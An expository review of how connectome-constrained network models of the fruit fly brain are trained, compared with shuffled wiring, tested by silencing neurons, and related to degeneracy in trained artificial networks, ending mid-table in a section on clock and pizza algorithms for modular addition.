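In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this problem with pairs of simulated networks. In each pair, a teacher network stands in for a brain whose wiring is known. A student network has the same wiring but isn't given the gains and other properties of the teacher's neurons. They trained the student by adjusting those properties until it reproduced the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then tested whether it also predicted the activity of the others. Two of the teachers used real fly wiring,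 one from a larva's movement circuit and one from the adult's head-direction system, which tracks the direction the fly is facing.

Wiring alone often leaves a network's activity undetermined. But when student networks were given the connectome and trained on a small number of recorded neurons, they predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance. The same approach failed without the connectome.

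The number of recordings needed depends on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the number of neurons. Dimensionality is roughly the number of separate patterns that combine to produce the activity. In the fly's compass, for example, a bump of activity moves around a ring of neurons as the fly turns, so the fly's heading largely determines what each neuron is doing. A much bigger network with equally simple activity might need no more recordings than the compass does. Researchers can also use the theory to estimate which neurons are most worth recording. In the example above, recording C again would add nothing, but recording either A or B would be enough to determine the activity of both.

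These results are a best case because the student and the teacher are the same kind of network, whereas models of real flies leave out gap junctions, neuromodulators and much else. A fly model could match the recorded neurons by using wrong gains to compensate for what it leaves out, and then get the unrecorded neurons wrong.

### Retraining the motion model

Flyvis, the model of the fly's motion vision, was trained on a task instead of on recordings. The group of models with the lowest task error had the correct preferred direction in its T4c cells, which suggested that task performance could help pick out the real mechanism. *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling* (Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii, 2026) tested whether this would happen again by retraining groups of these models under nominally identical conditions and comparing them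 with recordings from flies.

Task performance stayed similar, but the group with the lowest error did not reliably match the recordings. Small variations in the performance measure could also change which group ranked first. The study concluded that researchers need criteria besides task error to identify the mechanism.

The original result depended on a very small difference in average error between groups. Liu (2026) reports in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that the individual models' errors ranged from 5.13 to 5.74. A new model that Liu trained on the same wiring for as long as the originals had an error of 5.59, worse than most of them.

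The error scores are also uncertain. *FlyHack* points out that the released models come without a record of which film clips they were trained on. The most likely reconstruction of the training set includes 11 of the 16 clips in the original test set. If it is correct, a slightly lower error might partly reflect a better fit to clips the models were trained on.

### Illusions in flies and ordinary networks

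If flyvis's wiring makes it see as a fly does, it might share some of the fly's mistakes that ordinary networks do not make. *FlyHack* tested this by training convolutional networks, a standard type of image-processing network, to estimate motion in the same film. The smallest had 8,161 adjustable values, as many as flyvis and its decoder together, and the largest had almost a million.

One test used reverse-phi, an illusion in which a moving pattern seems to go backwards if its light and dark parts swap at every step. Flies and people both experience it. In one version, the stripes repeated every 30° and moved forward by 3.9° at a time. Swapping light and dark is equivalent to shifting the stripes by half a period, or 15°, so each step amounts to a forward shift of 18.9°. Because the pattern repeats every 30°, this looks identical to a backward shift of 11.1°, which is the shorter distance.

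At the speed that most favoured the illusion, 46 of the 50 flyvis models computed backward motion for these stripes. With wider stripes at another speed, 37 flyvis models did, as did all ten small and medium convolutional networks. At other combinations of width and speed, from 1 to 37 of the flyvis models and from none to 13 of the 15 convolutional networks made this error. The illusion is therefore poor evidence that a model has the fly's circuit, since many systems that estimate motion by matching patterns over time would make the same error.

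The second test used a stationary pattern in which brightness rises gradually, drops sharply and rises again. Real flies that see it turn towards the lighter end of the gradual slopes, and they turn much less if experimenters silence their T4 and T5 cells. *FlyHack* had predicted that at least 35 of the 50 flyvis models would report motion in the direction that flies turn. Only three did so for each orientation of the pattern, and none did so for both. The convolutional networks also failed the test.

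One possible reason is that training on a motion task penalises a model for detecting motion where there is none, which removes an imbalance that remains in the fly. The experiment did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, the fly's wiring and a realistic task were not enough to reproduce this response.

### Different circuits in the same wiring

The 50 flyvis models also differ in which cells they rely on. *FlyHack* silenced all the T4 and T5 cells in each model and tested whether the decoded direction and speed stayed about the same for eight clips of moving stripes. They did so for at most two clips in 40 models, three or four clips in eight models, and at least six clips in two models. For this task, those last two models hardly needed the cells that biologists consider the fly's main motion detectors. The silencing also removed eight of the decoder's 34 input types, so the other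 models may have failed either because the circuit could no longer compute the motion or because the decoder lost some of its usual input.

A second experiment avoided the decoder by measuring the T4 and T5 cells directly. It started with only the photoreceptors, the next layer of cells, and T4 and T5 active, then switched on other cell types one at a time, each time choosing the one that helped most. The search succeeded if at least six of the eight T4 and T5 subtypes regained roughly the direction tuning they had in the complete model. It succeeded in 25 models, usually after about seven additions, and failed in the other 25 even after 15. All 25 successful sets included Mi1, which real T4 cells also need, but the sets otherwise varied.

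Switching on only the cell types in the motion pathway that anatomists have described was enough in just four models. Random sets of the same size did far worse, so the known pathway matters in many models, but most models also depend on other cells.

This test was lenient because it compared each model with itself, not with a fly, and set no limit on how strongly the cells responded. When *FlyHack* added such a limit for six of the successful sets, only two still passed. In the complete models, 190 of the 400 preferred directions were within 45° of the fly's, compared with about 100 expected by chance. *FlyHack* detected no link between a model's task error and whether the search succeeded. An explanation derived from one trained model may therefore not apply to another with the same wiring, let alone to the fly.

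### What a shuffled connectome should preserve

Testing a model with shuffled connections, or null wiring, seems to be a simpler test. If the model does worse, it apparently depends on the real connections, though the result can depend on which features of the wiring the shuffle preserves.

*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) compared the fly's wiring with several randomised versions on visual tasks. The real wiring did slightly but consistently better than random wiring with a similar mix of short and long connections. It did worse than random wiring with no limit on length, whose extra long connections let signals reach more neurons in fewer steps. The fly's wiring may therefore be efficient for its length without being the best possible for the tasks.

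A shuffle can also introduce an unrealistic advantage. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) used simulated evolution to adapt agents with real or shuffled wiring, and the real wiring was at a disadvantage. In the real wiring, only 0.012% of the output from smell neurons goes directly to descending neurons, and the typical route takes three synapses. Two standard shuffles raised the direct share to more than 10% and shortened the typical route to one synapse.

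When Park used shuffles that kept the boundaries around the sensory and motor neurons intact, the real wiring's average disadvantage became negligible by a standard set in advance. Adding shortcuts to the real wiring improved its performance, but a similar number of changes elsewhere did not. The first comparison had therefore mostly measured the benefit of shortcuts that flies do not have.

In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) found that flyvis seemed to learn faster with its real wiring than with random wiring when both versions started from values trained on the real wiring, but not when both started from the same random values. Another apparent benefit of the real wiring, in the networks' average activity, disappeared when the random wiring kept each neuron's number of connections. These comparisons covered at most ten training steps, so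 they don't show which wiring would be better after full training.

### Three ways to tune a comparison

Even with a suitable null wiring, modellers still have to choose its neurons' properties. Liu distinguishes three ways to do this:

1. Transferred tuning: find properties that make the real wiring work, then use the same properties with the null wiring.
2. Separate tuning: find the best properties for each wiring.
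3. Restricted tuning: tune each wiring separately, but only within the range that measurements of real neurons allow.

Studies often tune a model on the real wiring and reuse the tuned values for the control. Shiu and colleagues, for example, chose their synapse strength using the real wiring and kept it for their shuffled control. Minnick and colleagues used the same value for both of their wirings, but nobody had chosen it for finding odours, so it should have favoured the real wiring less. Jin and colleagues instead trained FlyGM and its rewired controls separately.

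Transferred tuning can make the real wiring look better even when wiring makes no difference. A modeller who keeps only the settings at which the real wiring scores well will keep some that happen to suit that wiring in particular, and the null wiring will tend to score less well at those settings. If both wirings' scores follow the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ between them, the real wiring's expected false advantage is

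σ(1 − ρ)λ

Here λ is the average score of the settings that pass, measured in standard deviations above the overall average. At those settings, the real wiring scores λσ above its overall average and the null wiring scores ρλσ above its own, on average. The formula gives the difference between these two amounts. λ is about 0.80 if half the settings pass and about 1.75 if a tenth pass. With σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the false advantage would therefore grow from 0.04 to about 0.09.

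Liu measured the effect by labelling one shuffled wiring "real" and comparing it with others made by the same kind of shuffle. On average, the labelled wiring did better than the others for all six kinds of shuffle, by about 0.02 in a model of the mushroom body and by up to 0.18 in a model of the compass.

Flyvis is an even clearer example. Liu rotated its wiring by 180°, so that an input from above a cell came from below. With the same neuron properties, the rotated network does the same computation upside down, and a decoder that reversed its directions could read it almost perfectly. Liu calculated that the rotated wiring could typically get within 0.07 of the real wiring's error. Another null wiring, the scrambled one, swapped synapse counts between positions, which destroyed the spatial arrangement of each cell's inputs. The table shows the median error of five models, on a scale where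 always reporting no motion scores 5.77.

| Wiring | Properties and decoder copied from the real model | After 2,000 more training steps | After 20,000 more training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 5.25 | 5.26 | 5.33 |
| Rotated | 7.01 | 5.71 | 5.60 |
| Scrambled | 5.74 | 5.50 | 5.47 |

Copying the decoder made the rotated wiring worse than useless, because the decoder read every direction backwards. Further training helped, but the comparison still ranked a nearly equivalent wiring below a damaged one. Retraining a null wiring from a solution that suits the real one is therefore a fair test only if training continues long enough to remove the real wiring's initial advantage. Liu found that rankings were unstable even after much longer training.

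### When the real wiring loses

Separate tuning removes this bias, but it can give a misleading result if the best settings don't occur in any fly. Liu found such a case in the mushroom body. The model learned to associate 60 odours with reward or punishment, one after another, and its score was the proportion it still got right at the end. The null wiring swapped the output connections of Kenyon cells, including between their three subtypes. Liu tested 200 combinations of values for seven unmeasured properties.

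| Feature of the real wiring | Transferred tuning | Separate tuning | Restricted tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyon cells' output connections | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Separate dopamine neurons for reward and punishment | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |

A positive number means the real wiring scored higher. For the Kenyon cells' outputs, the result depends on how many of the active cells belong to a subtype called α′β′. These cells' outputs were less useful than average in the model, so the real wiring did worse as they became more active. The null wiring was unaffected because it mixed the subtypes' outputs. Both transferred and separate tuning favoured settings with few active α′β′ cells.

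In real flies, α′β′ cells are reportedly the most excitable subtype of Kenyon cell. They make up 17.7% of Kenyon cells, so they should make up a larger share of the active ones. Restricting the model to settings where they do reversed the result. Liu then wrote down predictions and repeated the experiment with new settings. The result reversed again, but only 11 of the new settings both met the restriction and allowed the real wiring to learn well.

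It would be wrong to conclude that the fly would learn better with shuffled wiring. Imaging suggests that a typical odour activates about 30% of the 917 α′β′ cells, 10% of the 1,771 αβ cells and 7% of the 2,489 γ cells. The α′β′ share of active cells is then

(0.30 × 917) / (0.30 × 917 + 0.10 × 1,771 + 0.07 × 2,489) ≈ 0.44

When Liu set the share close to this value, the model with the real wiring scored 0.51, where guessing would score 0.5. It learned well in only one of 120 settings. Real flies learn odours with this wiring, so the model must be missing something or have been given the wrong task. Liu suggests the model might lack a form of inhibition specific to each subtype. Until someone fixes the model, neither the advantage nor the disadvantage in the table is good evidence about how the fly's wiring affects learning.

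The dopamine result is more secure. Real flies have largely separate dopamine neurons for reward and punishment, which reach different parts of the mushroom body. Mixing up these connections made learning worse under every kind of tuning, and the mixed version did not do better with any combination of properties.

The compass results were similarly consistent. Liu tested whether the compass's bump of activity would persist in darkness, with no landmark to hold it in place. The real wiring kept the bump in 42% of 400 settings, while thoroughly rewired versions kept it in none. Liu could not use restricted tuning here because no independent measurements narrowed the range of properties, but the real wiring did better than the rewired versions under both other kinds of tuning.

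### Two maps of the same fly

All these comparisons treat the connectome as correct. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, examined how much that assumption matters. They compared maps of the compass circuit from four flies, and alternative versions of three of them that differed only in how researchers had processed the images or filtered the connections.

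Yad and Nabila's main measure compared how connection strength in two circuits depends on the angle between neurons around the compass, with 0 meaning that the circuits match. Maps of different flies were between 0.108 and 0.212 apart. Using a different program to detect synapses in the same fly changed its map by 0.084 or 0.090, depending on the filtering. Some of the apparent differences between flies could therefore be measurement error, although Yad and Nabila could compare detectors in only one fly.

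They also trained networks on each map to remember a heading. Most learned to, with an error of 0.3° to 1.6°. But when Yad and Nabila made all the connections 1% stronger or weaker, the error rose to between 10° and 28°. A compass must hold its activity steady at every heading, and a slight change in connection strength makes the activity drift or die away.

Networks this fragile could not work with another fly's map. Their median errors after a transfer were between 82° and 92°, close to the 90° expected from guessing. Training with noise made networks less sensitive but also less accurate. Yad and Nabila then readjusted about 30 gains, one for each cell type, in networks trained with noise. This reduced the median error from 45° to 8° when the new map differed only in filtering. It helped much less when the map came from a different synapse detector (83° to 61°) or a different fly (88°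 to 57°).

A real fly's compass is probably less finely balanced. In recordings from 15 flies, the bump gradually drifted relative to the fly's heading, much more in darkness than with a bright landmark in view. A trained model that stores headings almost perfectly may therefore work less like a fly than one that drifts and uses sensory input to correct the drift.

### What the wiring rules out

The compass also shows how wiring can constrain a mechanism more than it constrains behaviour. Liu's rewired compasses failed when only a few properties, each shared by a whole group of neurons, could be adjusted. In pilot experiments, Yad and Nabila trained networks with shuffled wiring that also learned to hold a heading, but stored it differently from networks with the real wiring. The activity for different headings formed a nearly round ring with the real wiring and a distorted loop with thoroughly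 shuffled wiring. An observer who measured only the remembered heading could miss this difference.

For some purposes, many details of the wiring hardly matter. When Liu swapped Kenyon cells' identities only within each subtype, learning showed no clear difference in 97% of settings. Rewiring the inputs to these cells made no clear difference in 99%. Flies might use those details for other tasks, such as sorting odours into categories, which Liu's task did not involve. But in this model, the wiring between cell types constrains learning far more than each cell's exact connections.

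The questions that wiring leaves open often depend on a few unmeasured properties. Liu examined 52 pairs, each made up of a claim about wiring and a property that an experimenter might measure. Measuring the property could reverse the conclusion in only two pairs, and in both the property was the share of active Kenyon cells that are α′β′.

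## Silencing neurons to tie a model to a mechanism

Two circuits that behave identically when intact can behave differently once the same unit is silenced, as the pair of linear systems showed. Researchers can use this difference to train models as well as to test them. They can record an animal both normally and with one kind of neuron switched off, then require a model to match the first recording when intact and the second when the corresponding part of the model is switched off.

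### Courtship with missing neurons

In *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to courting male flies, which chase a female and sing to her by vibrating a wing. Much of what a male sees reaches his central brain through a few dozen types of neuron. The team used 23 genetic lines to silence these neurons, usually one type per line, by making them produce a toxin that blocks their signals to other cells.

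They recorded 459 pairs of flies for up to half an hour each. The male had silenced neurons in 384 pairs and was a control in the other 75. Males with silenced LC10a or LC9 neurons often failed to chase the female, while those with silenced LC6 or LC26 neurons chased more persistently than normal. Silencing one cell type never impaired courtship as much as blindness did, which suggested that many cell types contribute.

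The team then trained a network by a method they call knockout training:

1. From the tracked positions of both flies, a program reconstructs what the male saw over the previous 300 milliseconds or so, as ten images.
2. A vision network reduces the images to the activities of 23 units, one for each genetic line. All the visual information has to pass through this bottleneck.
3. If the example comes from a male with silenced neurons, the program sets the matching unit to zero. For a control male, it leaves all 23 units on.
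4. A decision network uses the 23 activities to predict the male's forward, sideways and turning speeds, and the probability of each of three types of song.
5. Training adjusts both networks to bring these predictions closer to what the male actually did.

The team assigned units to cell types arbitrarily at the start, so a unit's label means nothing before training. Suppose a male's speed is *s* + *p*, where *s* is how large the female looks and *p* depends on her position. Cell type A signals *s* and cell type B signals *p*. In a network trained only on normal males, both units could carry (*s* + *p*)/2, since their sum would still be right. If *s* is 4 and *p* is 2, the network correctly predicts a speed of 6 for a normal male. But a male without A moves at a speed of 2, and the network with unit A set to zero predicts 3. Training can remove this error only by making unit B carry *p* alone.

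Some ambiguity remains, because unit B could carry 10*p* if the decision network divided it by 10. Cowley and colleagues also did not try to give the vision and decision networks a realistic structure, so the method ties the model to the fly only at the bottleneck. It can show what a cell type signals and how that affects behaviour, but not how the fly computes the signal.

### Predicting recordings from behaviour

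The team trained the model without neural recordings, so they could use recordings to test it. They held each male's head still, showed him videos of a moving artificial female, and recorded from five of the cell types using calcium imaging. The neurons responded reliably enough to compare with the model in 27 combinations of cell type and video.

On average, the matching units accounted for about 35% of the variation in these responses over time, after correcting for measurement noise (*R*² of about 0.35). Zanichelli and colleagues call this a 35% correlation, but *R*² is the square of a correlation, so the correlation would be about 0.59.

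The comparison was lenient in that the team fitted a smoothing filter and a threshold to the real responses and used a score that ignores sign, so a unit could score well even if its activity fell whenever the neurons' activity rose. But it was strict in allowing only one unit, chosen in advance, to predict each cell type. When the team used a weighted sum of all 23 units instead, *R*² rose to about 0.65. The model as a whole therefore contained much more information about the neurons than the matching units did, and knockout training had only partly put that information in those units.

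To find out what the silencing contributed, the team trained two other kinds of network on the same behaviour without using information about which neurons were silenced in each male. One kind never had a unit set to zero, and the other had random units set to zero. Both predicted the recordings significantly less well than the knockout network, but better than an untrained network. Normal and altered behaviour together therefore contained some information about the neurons, and including which neurons were silenced in the training improved the predictions.

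Knockout training's predictions of neural activity also varied less than those of the other methods over ten runs from different random starting points. The predictions still differed between runs for some cell types, and the team based its detailed analysis on the run that best predicted both behaviour and recordings.

### Cell types that work together

The team used the trained model for experiments that would be very hard to do in flies. They disabled its units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal worsened the predictions least. They held each disabled unit at its average activity instead of setting it to zero, because zero may be far outside the range in which the rest of the network normally works.

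Disabling any one unit made little or no difference to how well the model predicted normal males' behaviour, but disabling many at once had an effect. In one test, where the simulated female changed only in size, disabling ten of the units did not change the model's forward speed, but disabling the other 13 changed it greatly. Most units contributed to several behaviours, and each behaviour depended on several units. Even LPLC2, which detects looming objects and helps trigger escape jumps, affected how fast the model male moved towards the female.

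The wiring makes this plausible. In FlyWire, about 56% of the cell types that receive input from the silenced types receive it from at least two of them. But FlyWire maps a female brain, which may lack connections that males use in courtship, and shared targets do not prove that the cells work together. The team did not test the model's prediction by silencing these combinations in real flies.

### A neuron that stops grooming

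Another approach is to train a model on normal behaviour, silence or activate its neurons one at a time, and then try the most interesting manipulation in a fly. This requires the model's neurons to correspond to real ones.

When a fly cleans one antenna, it sweeps both front legs over it, tilts its head to bring it within reach, and lifts the other antenna out of the way. In *Centralized brain networks underlie body part coordination during grooming*, Özdil, Arreguit and colleagues (2024) tested whether each body part responds to feedback from the others, as the relay fly's legs do, or a central circuit directs them all. They glued flies' heads in place and removed their front legs or antennae, separately and in pairs. The other parts still made their usual movements, so the coordination does not depend on feedback from the missing or fixed parts.

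To find the central circuit, they built a connectome-constrained model of 827 neurons from FlyWire. They trained it, along with decoders that converted motor neuron activity into movement, to reproduce the head and antenna movements of ten flies. All 30 training runs reproduced the movements well, but the resulting networks did not all work the same way. They focused on three in which a motor neuron that probably lifts the antenna behaved realistically. It responded on only one side when one antenna received slightly more stimulation, and on neither side when both received the same.

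In these networks, the team found 18 neurons or groups of neurons that could tip the response to one side when activated. Silencing some of them had no effect, either because other neurons could do the same job or because the silenced neurons were already inactive. One inhibitory cell type, c23, seemed especially important. The c23 neurons on the two sides of the brain inhibit each other, which helps one side dominate and suppresses movements that would interfere with grooming.

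John (2026), in *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly*, reports that the team later tested c23 in living flies. When they activated it with light during grooming, the flies stopped almost immediately, as the model had predicted. Before the study, nobody had identified a role for c23 in grooming.

Özdil told John that c23 is "essential for grooming behavior", but this experiment does not establish that. Activating c23 shows what it can do, but the team would have to silence it to learn whether normal grooming depends on it. It is also fairly easy to predict that activating an inhibitory neuron in the grooming circuit will stop grooming. Activating c23 on one side only would be a more specific test. In the model, this favoured the antenna motor neuron on the same side, so a fly should lift that antenna and clean the other.

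### Measuring effects with random light

Researchers can also stimulate neurons to measure how strongly one affects another. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) calls the full set of these effects the "effectome" and proposes a way to estimate it.

Correlations between neurons are a poor guide to their effects because an unrecorded neuron may drive both. Suppose the activities of neurons X and Y are

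*X* = *L* + *Z*,  *Y* = β*X* + *Z*

Here β is the effect of X on Y, *Z* is a hidden input to both, and *L* is the effect of a laser that flickers at random and stimulates only X. The experimenter measures Y a moment after X, and *Z* changes too slowly to differ between the two. Fitting a straight line to measurements of X and Y gives a slope of

β + Var(*Z*) / (Var(*L*) + Var(*Z*))

where Var stands for variance. If X has no effect on Y, and *L* and *Z* vary equally, the slope is 0.5 when it should be 0. Collecting more data only makes the wrong answer more precise.

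The laser provides a way around this. Because its flicker is unrelated to *Z*, any relationship between the laser and Y must come through X. The ratio of covariances

Cov(*Y*, *L*) / Cov(*X*, *L*)

therefore equals β. Statisticians call *L* an instrumental variable.

Applying this to a whole brain would take an enormous amount of data, since FlyWire's neurons form about 15 billion possible pairs. Only about 0.01% of these pairs share a synapse, but small errors in the estimates for all the others would add up. Pospisil and colleagues therefore use the connectome as a prior, a starting guess that data can revise. For a single connection, the estimate is

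(*Sb* + *k*μ) / (*S* + *k*)

where *b* is the effect measured with the laser, and μ is a guess based on the number of synapses and their sign. *S* grows with the amount of data, and *k* sets how firmly the method holds to the guess. For two unconnected neurons, μ is 0 and *k* is large. If *k* is 900 and *S* is 100, a measured effect of 0.2 shrinks to 0.02, which removes most of the noise. If the effect is still 0.2 when *S* reaches 9,100, the estimate rises to 0.18. With enough data, the method can therefore detect effects that do not pass through synapses, such as those of neuropeptides.

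In simulations of the whole brain, the prior reduced the total squared error at least tenfold. The simulations favoured the method because they generated effects by randomly varying the connectome's values, and real effects may follow synapse counts less closely. The estimates also describe only small changes around the brain's current state, so they may not hold in other states.

Pospisil and colleagues did not try the method in flies. Doing so would require recording neurons' voltages, stimulating the same neurons independently, and matching each one to the connectome. The team says the techniques exist, but nobody had combined them in a fly when the paper appeared. They suggest starting with small circuits. In their linear model of the brain, the ten most persistent patterns of activity involve an average of only about 50 neurons each.

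### How silencing can mislead

The toxin in Cowley and colleagues' males was already active before the test, so other neurons could have had time to compensate for the silenced ones. Knockout training would wrongly attribute the effects of any such compensation to the missing unit, because the model uses the same connection strengths for every male. Silencing neurons briefly with light leaves much less time for compensation.

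Silencing also changes what an animal experiences. A male without LC9 neurons spends much less time near the female, so he sees different things from a control male. Cowley and colleagues suggest using virtual reality or robotic females to show every male the same scenes.

Genetic tools can affect the wrong cells too. *Inhibitory circuits control leg movements during Drosophila grooming* used genetic lines to target neurons in the nerve cord. Some of these lines also labelled cells in the brain, so the researchers repeated the activation experiments in headless flies, where brain cells could not cause the effects. In Cowley and colleagues' study, two lines each silenced two cell types together, and some of those types also had units of their own, so these units cannot correspond neatly to separate groups of cells. For the effectome, a laser that stimulated extra neurons would violate the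 assumption that it acts only through X.

Even a precise manipulation can be hard to interpret. KEYT's *UCSB researchers discover the interplay between opposing neurons* (2026) quotes the same grooming study, which found that flies groomed less both when the team silenced inhibitory neurons called 13B and when it activated them. If 13B neurons simply promoted or suppressed grooming, the two manipulations should have had opposite effects. Perhaps the neurons have to switch on and off at the right moments in each leg stroke, so holding them in either state disrupts the stroke. An experimenter who only silenced them might have concluded that they promote grooming.

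A neuron can also matter even if silencing it has no visible effect. In *A neural command circuit for grooming movement control*, Hampel, Franconville and colleagues (2015) found that the circuit for cleaning the antennae includes several parallel types of descending neuron, and that activating neurons at any stage of the circuit is enough to trigger grooming. A fly that loses one type might therefore still groom using another. Knockout training cannot reveal what a cell type responds to if silencing it leaves behaviour unchanged, as Cowley and colleagues acknowledge.

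Silencing one neuron type at a time can also fail to distinguish between rival explanations. If either A or B is enough to produce a behaviour in one fly, and any one of A, B and C is enough in another, then silencing any single type leaves the behaviour intact in both.

| Silenced | A or B is enough | A, B or C is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A | normal | normal |
| B | normal | normal |
| C | normal | normal |
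| A and B | behaviour lost | normal |

Only silencing A and B together distinguishes the two flies. With 23 cell types there are 253 pairs and 1,771 groups of three, far too many to test routinely. A model trained on single knockouts can only extrapolate to these combinations, but its predictions can help researchers choose which ones to test. Cowley and colleagues propose silencing or activating the cell types that, according to their model, work together.

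## Artificial networks that learn one task in different ways

Researchers can read every connection strength and switch off any unit in an artificial network, unlike in a fly, so they can check directly whether networks that behave alike also use similar mechanisms.

### Fifty networks per task

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks. In the flip-flop task, a network receives occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on several channels and must keep reporting the latest pulse on each. In delayed discrimination, it compares two pulses separated by a pause. The other two tasks were to produce a wave of a requested frequency and to track a position from speed and direction. The team trained 50 networks at a time from different random starting weights and stopped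 once the networks reached the same low error.

The team then measured degeneracy in three ways:

- **Behaviour:** They doubled the length of the trials, or of the pause in delayed discrimination, and measured how much the networks' errors varied. The networks had to differ in unfamiliar situations to score highly, since they all did about equally well in training.
- **Dynamics:** For each network, they fitted a matrix A that predicts the next moment's activity from the current activity. The distance between two networks is the smallest value of ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖, where C can be any rotation or reflection. Unlike canonical correlation analysis, this measure distinguishes the two linear systems described earlier.
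- **Weights:** The distance is the smallest value of ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖, where W₁ and W₂ hold the connection strengths between units and P renumbers the units. Renumbering makes no difference to how a network works.

The table shows how four changes affected the networks.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
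| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| More units | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty favouring simpler connections | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal activity, rather than just using the random activity patterns it started with. Harder tasks require more of it. Huang and colleagues think the weights became less alike partly because more feature learning moved them further from their random starting points. The result resembles the crab findings, in which animals had similar rhythms but very different channels and synapses.

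Similar dynamics did not guarantee similar behaviour in new situations. Networks with stronger feature learning had more similar dynamics on familiar trials, but their errors on longer trials varied more. The team suspects that these networks fitted the training trials too closely.

The effect of size also depends on the training method. The team kept the strength of feature learning constant as they added units. In ordinary training, larger networks often do less feature learning, which can make their dynamics less alike.

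### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argued in 2024 that the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can do it, so two networks that succeed are more likely to be similar. They call this the contravariance principle. It would explain why success at a demanding task could be better evidence about mechanism than success at walking in a straight line. Huang and colleagues' results support the principle for the networks' dynamics but not for their weights.

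Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved a version of the principle for layered networks. The result depends on nonlinearity. Many artificial units, including the neurons in flyvis, turn negative inputs into zero, so their response has a kink at zero. Suppose two units in one network receive the inputs *x* and *y*, while two units in another receive *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. Weighted sums can convert either pair of inputs into the other. But the first pair's outputs have kinks where *x* = 0 or *y* = 0, and the second pair's have kinks where *x* = −*y* or *x* = *y*. No weighted sum of the first pair's outputs can have kinks where the second pair's do, so the networks will differ at the next layer if that layer uses these units.

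Yamins and Nayebi work backwards from the output to show that if two networks match at the final layer, their individual units must also match at earlier layers, apart from differences in scale and some extremely rare exceptions. This result holds only if the networks are minimal, which roughly means that no unit is redundant, and the task is hard enough to make use of the kinks. They conclude that similarity between brains and artificial networks is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard tasks.

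Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that it is an open question whether brains are minimal in this sense. The theorem doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' finding about weights, because their networks didn't have to be minimal.

### Solutions that ordinary training misses

Many trained networks may agree on one solution even if the task has other good ones. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this by training networks to find a different solution.

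They first trained 40 ordinary networks on each of three tasks, varying the random starting weights and their scale. On each task, the networks all found essentially the same solution. They then trained a new network to minimise

task error + λ × similarity to an ordinary network

where λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. The similarity is how well weighted sums of the new network's activity can predict the ordinary network's activity, leaving out the activity that drives the output, which has to match if both do the task. The direction of prediction matters. If the penalty instead measured how well the ordinary network predicted the new one, the new network could keep the old solution and hide it among large amounts of irrelevant activity.

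In a flip-flop task with three channels, an ordinary network has eight stable states, one for each combination of +1 and −1, and its activity settles into the state that matches the latest pulses. One of the new networks learned the task without any of these stable states, and its activity oscillated instead. In a task that required remembering an angle, ordinary networks hold their activity still at one point on a ring, while the alternative network's activity kept rotating and the code for the angle rotated with it.

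The ordinary networks usually did better in conditions like those in training, but some alternatives did better when there was a lot of noise. One alternative remembered the angle more accurately than the ordinary networks when the noise was high and the delay was long, but less accurately when the delay was short. Since the alternatives and the ordinary networks fail in different conditions, they are different solutions to the task.

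Agreement between trained networks may therefore reflect the training method as well as the task. Qian and Pehlevan note that Pagan and colleagues found the same problem with their rats' task, where many trained networks covered only a small part of the range of solutions compatible with the neural data. But the alternatives are not necessarily more realistic. In a task similar to the rats', activity in the ordinary networks was more like recordings from animals than activity in the alternatives.

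These results can be reconciled with the large degeneracy that Huang and colleagues reported, because the two groups examined differences on different scales. Qian and Pehlevan's ordinary networks also varied somewhat in their dynamics, but they differed much less from one another than from the alternatives.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Researchers have worked out in detail two different algorithms for modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock face, where six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition that wraps around at 59. The networks they studied in the most detail represented each number as a point on a circle, or on several circles with the numbers in different orders.

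On a circle with *p* numbers in their usual order, the number *a* is at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 360°/*p*. Its coordinates are (cos *wa*, sin *wa*). The "clock" algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had discovered earlier, adds the angles of the two numbers by multiplying their coordinates:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

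It then gives every possible answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum.

The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre of the circle, although some are on opposite sides of the centre. The algorithm can tell which line a midpoint is on by doubling its angle, because directions 180° apart then become the same. Ordinary units can do this approximately, since they can compute absolute values and |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. The score for each answer is approximately

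|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

This is the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The table shows four sums on a 12-hour clock face, all with the answer 2, which is at 60°.

| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Direction of midpoint | Direction doubled | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
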